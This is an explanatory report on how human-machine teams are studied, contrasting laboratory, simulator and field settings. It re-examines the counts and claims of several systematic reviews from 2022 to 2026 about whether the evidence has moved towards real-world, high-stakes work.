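# Laboratory and Field Evidence in Human-Machine Teaming Research

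## What a human-machine team is and how one is tested

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous agents that have distinct roles and work interdependently towards a common goal. The machine agent can be a robot, an uncrewed aircraft or software with no body, provided it has some freedom to act on its own. Such teams are intended to do better than people or machines alone, particularly where conditions are uncertain and nobody can specify the whole task in advance. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that most of the work up to 2021 came from military research, but researchers now also study teams meant for hospitals, airliners, disaster sites and offices.

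Researchers use the terms human-AI, human-autonomy and human-agent teams, often for the same arrangement. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) surveyed the literature in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* and found no consistent definition. They describe a scale of increasingly close contact between people and technology, from coexistence through cooperation to collaboration, with teaming at the far end, where the two sides depend on each other as much as possible and share something like a social bond.

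The most important word in the definition is "interdependently", which covers several ways of working. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow four of them from the psychology of human teams. In pooled work, each member contributes separately. In sequential work, one member must finish before another can start, as in a study where an AI labels a photograph and a person then accepts or rejects the label. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members, and in intensive work everyone acts as a unit. One of the experiments they classify as intensive puts four people and an AI in charge of a simulated patient. The people diagnose and choose the treatment, while the AI suggests diagnoses and runs the ventilator. The literature treats both the photograph study and the patient study as research on human-AI teams.

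### Tools, automation and teammates

A calculator is a tool. It does nothing until someone presses a key, and the user decides what to do with the answer. An aircraft's autopilot is ordinary automation. It acts continuously without the pilot's hands on the controls, but only within a narrow task whose limits its designers fixed in advance. Lyons and colleagues compare a pilot setting a heading on the autopilot to someone choosing a floor in a lift.

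Their contrasting case is the autonomous wingman, a drone that flies beside a crewed fighter in the place of a trusted human colleague. The pilot's life depends on the autopilot and on the drone alike, yet the drone raises questions that the autopilot does not. Will it help when help is needed? Does it have the same picture of the threat? Because the pilot cannot predict its every move, he or she has to rely on some understanding of its aims. Lyons and colleagues conclude that a team needs five things: an agent with real authority to act, communication, some way for the person to grasp what the agent intends, shared mental models, and interdependence. (A mental model in this sense is a member's working knowledge of the equipment, the task and the other members, which lets him or her predict what will happen next.)

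Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between a tool and a teammate. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* gives a much looser definition, under which one human and one piece of automation make a team if they share knowledge and depend on each other's output. An autopilot might well qualify. Hughes and Habli doubt that an AI which only advises a person is more than a tool. Workers may also differ on whether the same machine is a teammate. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, workers discussed technology that they used and considered intelligent, and about one third of them regarded it as a teammate.

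The dispute matters because we may learn little about one arrangement from a result about another. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an endoscopist who reviews videos of lesions with AI support and a simulated intensive-care team that coordinates its work with an agent. The endoscopy study bears on how one doctor takes advice, while the intensive-care study bears directly on how several clinicians work together around a machine.

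### Where a team can be tested

Two standards for judging any test are internal validity and external validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that what the researcher changed caused the measured effect. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. Researchers increase internal validity by removing whatever might interfere with the result, but this often reduces external validity because what they remove may be a large part of the job.

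Researchers have the most control when the task is on a screen, in a laboratory or online. The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* is typical. Each participant monitored four agents that detected objects during a mission, and the researchers varied how much the agents did. At the lowest of four levels, the agents found an object and the person identified it as friendly, neutral or enemy. At the second level the agents suggested an answer, and at the third they marked the target for the person to confirm or change. At the highest level the agents marked the target and the person could step in to correct them. Every participant worked at all four levels, and the researchers rotated the order so that practice and tiredness would not always favour the same one. If performance differs between levels in a design like this, the level of autonomy is a likely cause. However, participants have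 no commander on the radio and no other duties, and nobody will die if they answer wrongly.

Such studies usually run on a testbed, a simulated task environment that researchers build or adapt to observe teams under controlled conditions. A testbed can be simple. Of the experimental papers Hughes and Habli examined, 29 used an experiment or simulation and 17 used a commercial game, such as *Overcooked*, in which players prepare and deliver food, or the car-football game *Rocket League*. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) lists other testbeds, including search and rescue in *Minecraft* and a spaceship in virtual reality.

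A high-fidelity simulator reproduces the displays, controls and timing of the real workplace, so that pilots or clinicians can do something close to their own job. The researcher can give every crew the same engine failure at the same minute, which nobody could do in a real aircraft with passengers. But mistakes in a simulator don't have real consequences, and failures don't surprise participants, because they expect something to go wrong. Professionals' time is also expensive, so a study may have too few crews to detect anything but large effects.

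In a live exercise, the equipment is real but the emergency is staged. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* mentions arenas that imitate disaster sites for rescue robots, and a study in which researchers interviewed pilots about their trust in the AI aboard a real aircraft. The researcher still writes the scenario but no longer controls the weather, the radio link or mechanical faults. Runs differ from one another and are expensive, and safety rules exclude the worst conditions, which may be where the team most needs testing.

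In a supervised trial, the team does real work, with real patients or cargo, but there are limits on what the agent may do. For example, a doctor might check each of its findings. The researcher can often still decide which sites or cases get the agent, sometimes at random, which keeps the comparison fair, but can't control the workload, the staff rota or the internet connection. Supervision also distorts the results slightly, because the supervisor catches errors that would go unnoticed in ordinary use.

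In routine deployment, nothing about the setting is artificial, but the researcher is only an observer, working from logs, incident reports and perhaps figures from the year before the system was introduced. If results improve, the cause could be the agent, new staff or an unrecorded software update. Often there is no record of the right answer, so an error that both the person and the agent missed goes undetected. External validity is as high as it can be for that workplace, but internal validity may be poor, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another.

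### Hidden operators and repeated measurement

The agent in an experiment can be simulated, just as the task can. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a hidden person plays the agent while the participants believe they are working with a machine. This lets researchers study teamwork with abilities that no available machine has, or that would take years to build, and introduce a mistake at exactly the moment they want one. However, a person is an unrealistically capable substitute for a machine. The hidden operator understands half-finished sentences, notices when a teammate is struggling, and fails in human ways. These experiments therefore give good evidence of how people behave towards what they believe is an agent, but much weaker evidence of how a team with a working agent would perform. The method can be used in a bare laboratory or a full cockpit simulator, so a study with realistic surroundings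 may still have an unrealistic agent.

Most experiments compare conditions within a session or two. A longitudinal study measures the same people or teams repeatedly over weeks, months or years. Comparing beginners with experienced users on a single day is a poor substitute, because people who disliked the system may already have stopped using it. Following the same people avoids this problem, provided they do not drop out and the developer does not change the agent partway through. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, the organisational psychologist Tom O'Neill observes that all the outcomes researchers usually measure, including trust and workload, can change over time, but that researchers almost never study how they change.

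### Three properties that are easily confused

A study of teams can have a simulated task, a short duration or student participants without having the other two, but critics of laboratory research on teams tend to object to all three together.

If a crew of serving pilots returned to the same simulator every month for two years, the study would be long and have the right participants, but the task would be simulated. If the same pilots made one flight in a real aircraft with an AI aboard, the task would be real but the study would be short. A hospital that tried out an agent for a year only with volunteers keen on new technology would study a real task over a long period, but the volunteers would be unlike the rest of its staff.

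Whether participants are representative depends on whom the result is meant to apply to. Students are a poor stand-in for fighter pilots, but they are the right participants for an experiment, also in Hughes and Habli's set, in which groups of six to eight complete management coursework with an AI. Much the same is true of ad hoc teams, which form for a single task and then disband. Although such teams can seem artificial, an emergency response team may form this way, and an experiment on strangers who have never used the agent could suit it rather well.

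Readers can also easily misjudge a study's length from the way reviewers describe it. Because not all papers specified a team's lifespan, Hughes and Habli label teams "long term" or "ad hoc" according to how long the team would probably last if the task were real, rather than how long participants took part. A person who spends one session classifying pictures with an AI may therefore belong to a "long term" team.

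Separating the properties matters because each needs a different remedy. Recruiting nurses instead of students does not lengthen a twenty-minute session, and a more convincing simulator changes neither the participants nor the session length.

### Why time could matter

People's trust in an agent is likely to change as they use it. A team needs calibrated trust, which matches what the agent can do, so that people rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Calibration takes experience of both, and a short session may include few or no errors. Suppose that an agent errs on average once in 200 cases, independently each time. A participant who sees 40 cases has about an 18 per cent chance of meeting at least one error, while someone who handles 5,000 cases in a year can expect about 25. Researchers can plant extra errors, but participants then learn to work with a less reliable agent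 than the one that will be installed. Months of correct answers may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias is hard to detect in a single session in which every participant is alert and curious.

Shared expectations also take time to form. Citing research on human teams, Lyons and colleagues note that cohesion develops only once members have worked together or at least got to know each other, and that shared mental models develop through communication. They also describe a two-player game in which one spaceship draws a fortress's fire so the other can attack it from behind. Human players who adapted when they changed partners did better as a team. The first few rounds with a new partner, human or machine, may therefore understate how well the pair can eventually perform.

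Other changes have the opposite effect. A person who hands a task to an agent gets less practice at it, and may do it worse when the agent fails. This deskilling is very unlikely to appear in a test that lasts an afternoon. Staff under pressure also invent workarounds, such as silencing an alert that is usually wrong or entering whatever value lets them proceed. Some workarounds are sensible repairs to a bad design, while others remove a check that safety depended on. In either case, after six months the team no longer works quite as it did when researchers tested it. Researchers need to measure how large these changes are and whether the good ones outweigh the bad.

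Drawing on a review of 76 studies, O'Neill described the research as entirely laboratory-based, with ad hoc teams of students doing low-stakes simulated tasks. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) report a shift since 2020 towards applied and higher-stakes contexts, though they too call for more studies in context and over time. This report examines the claim that the evidence on human-machine teams still comes mostly from settings unlike those in which the teams will work.

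## The 2022 review of 76 studies

O'Neill's description of the field came from a review he wrote with Nathan McNeese, Amy Barron and Beau Schelble, *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*. The journal *Human Factors* published it online in 2020 and in print in 2022. By then researchers in engineering, computer science and psychology had run many experiments on people working with autonomous agents, but nobody had reviewed them systematically. The four wanted to know how many empirical papers there were, which variables researchers studied most and what made the teams effective.

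### What counted as a team

The review included a paper if it reported empirical research and the team it studied had interdependent work, a common goal and a distinct role for the agent. The agent also needed some agency, meaning that it directed its own behaviour to some degree. These rules excluded purely theoretical papers and experiments in which a machine only carried out a fixed function for its operator. O'Neill explains that people had been using the term "human-autonomy teaming" loosely and confusing it with automation, so it needed a clearer definition.

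Agency is a matter of degree, so any cutoff for what counts as an agent is partly a choice. Berretta and colleagues point out that the review relied on levels of automation, a scale much like the four levels in the object-detection experiment, on which a machine ranks higher the more it decides without asking anyone. They object that the scale is too crude to describe complex work between people and machines, and that it draws attention to what the technology can do instead of how team members support each other. The objection seems fair, because an agent could rank near the top and still ignore its teammates completely.

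O'Neill and McNeese have also described the threshold differently. O'Neill's slides require a "degree of agency", while McNeese's *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* requires a "significant degree". An agent that makes a few small decisions within narrow limits might meet the first threshold but not the second.

The full definition also requires people to recognise the agent as a distinct member of the team, but O'Neill acknowledges that the studies did not always establish whether participants saw it that way. He and his colleagues assumed, based on other research, that they probably did. This may be too optimistic, given the survey in which only about a third of workers regarded the intelligent technology they used as a teammate. But participants may be more willing to accept an agent as a teammate if the experimenter has just introduced it as one.

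The total of 76 depends on the review's search and selection criteria, and reviews with different criteria have reached different totals. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) searched mainly the human-computer interaction literature with a much wider set of terms and kept 133 papers. Hughes and Habli searched titles and keywords for the phrase "human-AI teaming" and found 54 experimental studies.

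### Laboratories, students and testbeds

O'Neill states that "all" of the research was laboratory-based, with teams of students, in a list of limitations at the end of his slides for the US National Academies. But the same sentence ends with "few empirical field studies" in brackets. If "all" is literally true of the 76 papers, none of them should be a field study.

Most likely, O'Neill used "all" as a presenter's shorthand for a very strong pattern, and the words in brackets are more exact. Alternatively, he may have known of a few field studies outside the 76. Either way, "nearly all" is the strongest claim his statement safely supports. The claim about students needs the same caution, since a sweeping sentence on a slide is weak evidence that no experiment recruited pilots or soldiers. However, the difference between "all" and "nearly all" hardly changes what a hospital or an airline can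 learn from the review, because a handful of field studies, spread over different agents and kinds of work, could not show whether the laboratory findings hold for any one of them.

The choice of testbed also matters. Several of the best-known findings come from experiments with simulated drone crews in an environment that O'Neill calls by its initials, CERTT UAV-STE. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a research team that set out to design a new testbed found in its first search of the literature that there was no consensus testbed and that each laboratory had developed its own.

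Both habits make the evidence weaker than it would seem from the number of papers. Three papers that use the same simulated drone and nearly the same agent provide less evidence than three independent tests, because the peculiarities of that drone and agent could affect all three results. When laboratories use different testbeds, disagreements between them are hard to interpret. If one group finds that a talkative agent helps and another finds that it distracts, the cause could be a difference in the agents, the participants, or the time each game leaves for reading messages.

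### What the researchers measured

O'Neill counted how many of the 76 studies measured each of the most common outcomes. Most studies measured more than one, so the counts add up to more than 76.

| Outcome | Studies | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 70 (92%) | How well the team or its members did the task |
| Workload | 39 (51%) | How much of a person's attention and effort the task takes up |
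| Trust | 24 (32%) | How far a person expects the agent to help in an uncertain situation |
| Situation awareness | 23 (30%) | Whether a person knows what is going on and what is likely to happen next |
| Coordination | 15 (20%) | How well members time and combine their actions and messages |
| Shared mental models | 6 (8%) | How far members have the same understanding of the task and of each other |

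Researchers usually score performance from the record of the task. McNeese describes composite team scores that combine time, accuracy, objectives completed and resources used. These scores are objective, but their meaning depends on the testbed. A score of 400 points in a drone simulation can't be compared with 12 rescued victims in a disaster game. Researchers also choose the weights in the composite, and that choice can determine whether a fast, careless team outscores a slow, careful one.

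Researchers often measure workload with a questionnaire in which participants rate how demanding the task felt, and they commonly use questionnaires to measure trust too. Situation awareness is harder to ask about directly because people do not know what they have missed. One common solution is to freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask participants where things are and what is about to happen.

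Almost every study measured team performance, but only one in five looked at coordination and fewer than one in twelve at shared mental models, which Lyons and colleagues consider essential to a human-machine team. O'Neill calls the selection of outcomes narrow and haphazard. His proposed model of effectiveness also includes the development of people's skills and the team's viability, meaning its capacity to learn and keep working well in future. Neither is among the six most common outcomes, though both would matter a great deal to an organisation planning to keep the agent for ten years.

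He also complains that researchers often ignored the difference between individuals and teams, or mixed the two. For example, a study may measure each person's trust but score the mission for the whole team. Suppose two people on one team rate their trust in the agent at 90 and 10 out of 100, and two people on another team both rate it at 50. Both teams average 50, but on the first team one person may accept everything the agent proposes while the other rechecks it all. An analysis that compares average trust with team performance would miss this difference.

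### One score for something that changes

O'Neill observed that researchers almost never study how outcomes change over time, and this applies to every row of the table. Experimenters typically took one measurement, or a single average for a whole session, and compared it between conditions. Exceptions include some of the drone-crew experiments, which followed how coordination developed.

An invented example shows what this can hide. Two participants work with the same agent for 50 minutes and rate their trust in it from 0 to 100 every ten minutes.

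| Minutes | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Participant B | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A and B both score 60 on a questionnaire at the end, but A started suspicious and is coming to rely on the agent, while B started with complete faith and is losing it. If the trends continued for another 20 minutes, A would be at 80 and B at 40. A might then need a warning about the agent's weaknesses, and B might need a reason not to switch it off. Repeated measurement would reveal this difference only if the researcher reported each person's scores separately, because the average stays at 60 throughout.

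Real data can show equally large changes in trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked reliably, then fell sharply after trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether the pump had failed. When the review appeared, researchers had therefore known for almost thirty years how to measure changes in trust in the laboratory, without a field study or a long experiment.

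A single score can also fail to show how easily trust will change. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* discusses a model in which trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. In the simplest form of such a model, α increases by 1 each time the agent succeeds, β increases by 1 each time it fails, and expected trust is α/(α + β). A new user with α = 6 and β = 4 and an experienced user with α = 60 and β = 40 both have an expected trust of 0.60. After one more failure, the new user's trust falls to 6/11, or about 0.55, while the experienced user's falls only to 60/101, or about 0.59. People may react more strongly to failures than to successes, as Lee and Moray's participants did, and a model can account for this by giving failures more weight.

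*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes how trust research has since begun to move from surveys before or after an experiment to measuring how trust forms, breaks and recovers from moment to moment. Some researchers now group people by how their trust changes over time, which would put A and B in different groups.

Wang and colleagues extend the complaint to the review itself. O'Neill and colleagues organised their findings as inputs, such as the agent's characteristics, which lead through various processes to outputs, such as performance. Wang and colleagues consider this framework too static because it treats the team's roles and goals as fixed. Their criticism of the framework is reasonable, but O'Neill and colleagues had already called for a dynamic theory and for close study of how team members interact from moment to moment. They also could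 hardly report trends that most of the original experimenters had not recorded.

### What the studies found

The review groups the findings by what experimenters varied: the agent's characteristics, the make-up of the team, the task, differences between people, training and communication. It gives the general direction of the results in each group, but no average effect sizes, so a "positive" finding could be large enough to justify buying an agent or too small to notice at work.

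Teams with an agent tended to perform worse than all-human teams. McNeese attributes this mainly to designers, who had not given the agents the behaviour that teamwork requires. O'Neill similarly concluded that agents needed to anticipate their teammates' needs better, since they mostly reacted to events or followed a program. An agent that only answers requests takes up its teammates' time and attention, because they have to ask for information that a good colleague would pass on unprompted. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a later review of work in shipping and related fields, gives much the same explanation for why mixed teams scored low on a test of coordinated awareness, particularly when something unexpected happened.

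This finding depends more than any other on the agents of the period. Every experiment in the review predates the general-purpose chatbots that spread from late 2022, and an agent that can follow a conversation and infer what someone is trying to do might remove part of the deficit. Even at the time, the result was not universal. McNeese cites a 2021 study in which mixed teams beat human-only ones, and adds that the comparison depends heavily on the complexity of the task. The finding that agents were no more useful on difficult tasks than on easy ones may also be out of date. People need more help with hard tasks, but those tasks were often hard for the agents of the period too.

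Higher levels of agent autonomy tended to produce better outcomes. This is compatible with the advantage of human-only teams, because a more autonomous agent can improve on a less autonomous one and still do worse than a human. For example, a crew might score 50 with an agent that needs approval for everything, 60 with one that acts on its own, and 70 with a human in its place.

The benefit of autonomy depends especially on the task. In a simulation with limited consequences, an agent that acts without waiting saves time and an unreviewed error loses only a few points, so the average score may well go up. In an operating theatre, one such error could outweigh a thousand small time savings, and the average over a short session would probably not include it. Autonomy also looks better in experiments with a fairly reliable agent than in those with an agent that often fails. Kargarnovin and colleagues,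 who included more applied studies, later found that more autonomy was not uniformly beneficial or harmful.

Interdependence between people and agents also led to positive outcomes, although this too presumably depends on the task. If two jobs are unrelated, making one wait for the other will only slow both down.

The findings on training and communication probably depend less on the technology. Training people and agents to work as a team consistently improved results, and the quality of communication helped more reliably than its frequency. McNeese mentions several kinds of training, including cross-training, in which members learn each other's roles, and perturbation training, in which the trainer disrupts the task so that the team practises adapting. But the participants were mostly students who had never worked together, and beginners usually gain the most from training, so a crew with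 ten years' experience might improve much less. McNeese wants more research on training, particularly on what it should contain when a teammate is an AI.

Whether the benefit of training carries over outside the laboratory depends partly on why training works. O'Neill and colleagues considered the lack of such explanations the most important gap in the literature. Experimenters often showed that changing an input changed an outcome without testing the process that linked them. Trained teams may do better because people have learned the quirks of one agent, in which case they will need new training whenever the developer updates it. If people have instead learned to state clearly what they need, the benefit could last through updates and perhaps extend beyond the laboratory.

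## What later reviews found, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have published many more experiments on human-machine teams since O'Neill and colleagues found that nearly all of the evidence came from laboratories. The direct way to learn whether the gap between laboratory and field evidence has narrowed would be to count, every few years, how many studies observed people doing their own work and for how long. Later reviewers instead counted related things, such as the area of work that researchers had in mind, the testbeds they used, or the number of people in each team. Their totals need some checking before they can show whether the gap has narrowed.

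The reviewers also had little theory to guide them. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, observed that many theories explain and predict how human teams perform, but none yet did so for teams with agents. Some reviewers therefore borrowed categories from research on human teams, including a team's life span, which is easy to misread.

### Games, simulations and a few student projects

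Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers that used the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant and appeared before April 2025. After removing duplicates and papers on other subjects, they had 252. They discarded 111 because these papers used "human-AI teaming" for the performance of any system that included people and AI, without further describing the set-up. Of the remaining papers, 57 described experiments, but four of those experiments involved no AI. The other 53 papers reported 54 studies, which Hughes and Habli sorted by environment.

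| Environment | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment or simulation | 29 | 54% |
| Commercial game | 17 | 31% |
| Game or platform built for the study | 6 | 11% |
| Educational setting | 2 | 4% |
| Total | 54 | 100% |

The rows add up to 54, so each study appears once, and 23 studies (43%) took place in a game. The team-size figures add up to 58 because four papers tested both one person with two AIs and two people with one AI. This double counting does not affect the largest group, the 34 studies (63%) in which one person worked with one AI. Only 15 studies had more than one person on the team in any condition. Flight crews, surgical teams and rescue teams all have several people, so the most common experiment leaves out the coordination between people that an agent might help or disrupt.

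The table has no row for a hospital, a cockpit or an office, but "experiment or simulation" describes a method more than a place, so that row may include a few studies of real work. In one of the two known examples, the management coursework described earlier, students tracked their project, generated ideas, summarised sources and drafted reports while an AI answered their prompts. In the other, doctoral students kept a diary of progress on their theses and an AI analysed the entries. The two studies in the "educational setting" row appear to be a course in which groups of two to five built and flew a spacecraft with feedback from an AI, and an exercise in which students learned to connect a computer network.

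That makes four studies, or 7 per cent of the total, in which participants did something close to their own work, and all four involved students. Some of these studies probably lasted longer than the rest, because keeping a diary and doing group coursework usually take more than one session, but Hughes and Habli do not record how long any of them ran. Mistakes also had milder consequences than in medicine or aviation, since a bad suggestion from the AI might have lost a student some marks or wasted a week.

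The agents changed more than the tasks did. Several of the newer studies use large language models, which were not yet usable when researchers ran most of the earlier experiments. In one, a language model suggests clues in the word game *Codenames*, and in another it prepares food in *Overcooked*. Hughes and Habli found that the most common kind of study overall had one person and one AI playing a game together to win.

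Hughes and Habli also grouped the studies by how each team organised its work. In the largest group, with 18 studies, an AI recommends something and one person makes the final decision. In one of these studies, the task was to label photographs of churches, golf balls and breeds of dog. In the next group, with 11 studies, teams of at least three members do different jobs and work closely together, such as a pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator on a simulated reconnaissance flight. A finding about how a team shares leadership would be hard to apply to a team in which one person always decides. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the 54 studies would be excluded if the field required an agent to have abilities its teammates lack and to count as more than a tool. They add that such unclear boundaries complicate safety analysis.

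### "Long term" teams in short experiments

Hughes and Habli label 20 of the 54 studies "long term" and 34 "ad hoc". The "long term" label does not indicate that a study was longitudinal, so the count does not show a large improvement on the earlier evidence.

They record a team's life span as how long it would probably last in real work, even if the participants took part only briefly. Deciding whether to admit someone to a building and checking X-rays of luggage both count as "long term", because either could be somebody's job.

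A study's label can even contradict its length. The spacecraft course is "ad hoc" because a team would build the craft once and disband, although the course may well have lasted longer than a session of sorting pictures. Of the 20 "long term" studies, only the management coursework and the thesis diary clearly involved work participants would have done anyway. Hughes and Habli knew that the category fitted experiments poorly and left it out when they grouped the studies.

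To judge whether a study was longitudinal, a reader needs to know the number of sessions, the time between the first and last measurements, and how many participants dropped out. Hughes and Habli propose a 12-question checklist for reporting on human-AI teams, which would make future reviews much easier. It covers the team's life span but not the duration of the experiment, so a researcher could complete it without revealing whether participants worked with the agent for minutes or months.

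### Application domain and test setting

Kargarnovin and colleagues are more optimistic. They searched five databases for "human-AI teaming", "human-AI collaboration" and variations on them, and kept 104 peer-reviewed studies from 2015 to August 2025 that had human participants. They describe "a clear shift since 2020 toward higher-stakes, applied settings". Aviation, military and defence work accounts for 12 per cent of the studies, emergency response and public safety for 11 per cent, and healthcare for 9 per cent. Games make up 19 per cent. The largest category, at 22 per cent, is general teamwork not tied to a particular industry.

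Together the three high-stakes categories make up almost a third of the set. Interpreting this share requires distinguishing application domains from test settings. An application domain is the kind of work researchers want to inform, such as defence or medicine, while a test setting is the place and conditions in which participants worked. An experiment in the defence domain can take place in a university computer room.

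Kargarnovin and colleagues assigned each study to one domain according to its main task setting or intended use. They put drone studies under military and defence operations, and studies of triage or medical advice under healthcare. A study in which students steer a simulated drone therefore counts as a defence study, just as a study of serving officers on exercise would.

The overlap between the two reviews shows how the rule works in practice. Kargarnovin and colleagues place a 2025 study by Islam and colleagues under military operations. Hughes and Habli appear to include the same study, and they record its environment as a simulation. In it, one person shows five drones how to move and corrects their mistakes. The healthcare category is similar. Of its nine studies, one simulated an intensive-care unit, another simulated triage in a pandemic, and a third compared the opinions of clinicians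 and data scientists about AI in critical care. A fourth seems to have used CAJA, a platform on which, according to Hughes and Habli, people separate defective boxes from sound ones. That study was presumably meant to apply to medical decisions.

Hughes and Habli recorded each study's domain and environment, so their data allow a rough check of how often the two match. Their review includes seven studies on aviation, the military or space, five on disaster response and one on healthcare. Nine of these 13 took place in simulations and the other four in games or similar environments, including *Minecraft* and the military game *Arma III*, so none took place in the real setting it was about.

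A study's domain label is still somewhat useful. A drone simulation can reproduce the time pressure and divided attention of a real mission, and it is probably a better guide to how drone crews work than a quiz. But readers cannot tell from the label whether professionals took part, whether errors had consequences, or whether the agent had to work with poor data and a failing radio link.

### Testing the claim of a shift

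The shares also cover the whole decade at once, so they don't show a trend. But Kargarnovin and colleagues list the year and domain of every study, and counting the studies in their three high-stakes categories by year gives the following result.

| Year | All studies | High-stakes domains | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 2021 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| 2022 | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| 2023 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
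| 2024 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| 2025 (to August) | 15 | 7 | 47% |

The share of studies in high-stakes domains rises and falls with no clear trend. It was 35 per cent in 2021 and 2022 combined, and 27 per cent from 2023 onwards. The figure for 2025 is high, but it comes from 15 studies, and four fewer in high-stakes domains would have lowered it to 20 per cent. Only six studies date from before 2021, far too few to show what the field was like before the supposed shift. Researchers are publishing more studies of high-stakes work than they used to, but also more of every other kind.

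Kargarnovin and colleagues base the claim mainly on a different analysis, a map of keywords. They took every keyword that occurred at least ten times in the records from their database searches and coloured it by the average publication year of the papers that used it. "Machine learning" and "decision-making" were older terms, while "trust", "collaboration" and "healthcare" were newer. The map is reasonable evidence that researchers have changed the subjects they write about, but very weak evidence about where they run their tests, because it would look the same if every recent author who used the word "healthcare" had worked in a simulator. Kargarnovin and colleagues warn that the map depends on the threshold they chose and may favour established topics over emerging ones.

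The reviewers also did not weight the studies by quality. They said they chose a systematic review over a scoping review partly because a systematic review includes a quality assessment. But they did not formally appraise the individual studies, because they said one scoring instrument could not fairly compare laboratory experiments, simulations and field studies. That is a good reason not to use a single instrument, but they could have used a different one for each design. Without any weighting, a small experiment with an obvious flaw counts as much towards the 104 as a careful trial.

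Kargarnovin and colleagues say that the 104 studies include field studies, but they do not say how many. In one of the more applied studies, remote workers who were more skilled at using AI assistants reported better teamwork with the AI and were more engaged in their work. These were people in real jobs, but the study measured engagement, which Kargarnovin and colleagues point out is different from doing the task accurately. They also suggest reading several of the applied studies as descriptions of where AI fits into a job, because those studies did not directly evaluate performance.

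The review is more encouraging about another of O'Neill's complaints, that researchers rarely studied change. In one experiment, people's trust fell quickly when an AI became less accurate and recovered only partly after the accuracy returned. In simulated rescues, participants handed over more of the work as they became familiar with the agent. In another experiment, people overestimated their AI teammates and did not fully learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even with repeated feedback. Researchers had found ways to study such changes decades earlier, but they now seem to use them more often. However, these changes happened within experiments, and Kargarnovin and colleagues do not report how long the experiments lasted. They end by asking for longitudinal field studies and better testbeds that simulate high-consequence situations.

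### Testbeds and the stages of a team

In *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming* (2024), Chung, Holder and colleagues classified 25 testbeds used in 68 empirical studies. Xi Jessie Yang, one of the group, explains in the University of Michigan's *A common language to describe and assess human agent teams* (2025) that the field was growing fast and had become fragmented, and that the lack of a comprehensive review made it very difficult to combine results.

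On average, each testbed served fewer than three studies, so the earlier difficulty of comparing results from different testbeds remained.

Like Hughes and Habli, Chung and colleagues adapted a scheme for human teams. Its nine dimensions include the team's composition, how members depend on each other, who has authority, how messages travel, and the team's life span. Life span is helpful because a testbed built around a single mission may be unsuitable for questions about crews who work together for years. But life span is again a property of the team, so the caution about Hughes and Habli's labels applies here too. A testbed that represents a permanent team may have been used with each group of participants for only an hour.

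All nine dimensions describe the team, not how closely the task resembles real work. The group's later paper, *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Human-Agent Teaming Testbeds* (Chung, Holder and colleagues, 2026), extends the scheme to ten dimensions, which according to Kargarnovin and colleagues include the task environment. This makes it easier to compare simulations, but a review of testbeds still cannot show how common field studies are, because a study of people doing their own jobs has no testbed to classify.

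Wang and colleagues treat time differently, dividing a team's development into four phases. People and agents first form the team, then work out tasks and roles, then develop as a team, and finally improve how they work. Wang and colleagues find that research often isolates one phase, or one problem such as calibrating trust, and neglects the need to adapt in real use. In many experiments the researcher has already chosen the members and fixed their roles, so participants miss the first phase and much of the second. Covering all four phases also doesn't make a study long-term, since a researcher could lead a team through them in an afternoon and learn little about what happens after a year.

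### What changes when reviewers read the whole paper

Every count so far depends on reviewers classifying the studies correctly. Shi and colleagues tested how much the classification changes after a full reading. They built a list of 419 records from titles and abstracts, using a wide range of terms for human-AI, human-agent and human-autonomy teaming and for collaboration with AI. They then chose 86 papers to read in full. Of these, 74 initially looked like core studies, which report direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After reading them, they moved 36 of the 74 out of the core group.

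Most of the 36 papers that Shi and colleagues moved out of the core group were still useful. Sixteen helped explain a mechanism and 12 provided background or theory, but the other eight did not describe the arrangement of people and AI well enough for anyone to reconstruct it. One of the papers whose title refers to a teammate, for example, models a single person overseeing an AI. Shi and colleagues also moved four of 12 apparently marginal papers into the core group.

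The kinds of team also changed. For each paper, the table compares the arrangement Shi and colleagues expected when they chose it with the one they found.

| Arrangement | Expected | Found on full reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person and an AI | 12 | 27 |
| Several people working as peers | 24 | 23 |
| Workplace or organisation | 14 | 8 |
| Clinic, or another expert with a client | 10 | 5 |
| Governance or oversight | 14 | 2 |
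| Teaching group | 12 | 2 |
| Review, theory or unclear | 0 | 19 |

Fifty papers had appeared to study workplaces, clinics, oversight or teaching, but only 17 ended up in those categories. The category for studies with one person and an AI more than doubled in size. Claims that research has moved into applied settings may therefore be unreliable if they rely on what titles, abstracts and keywords mention.

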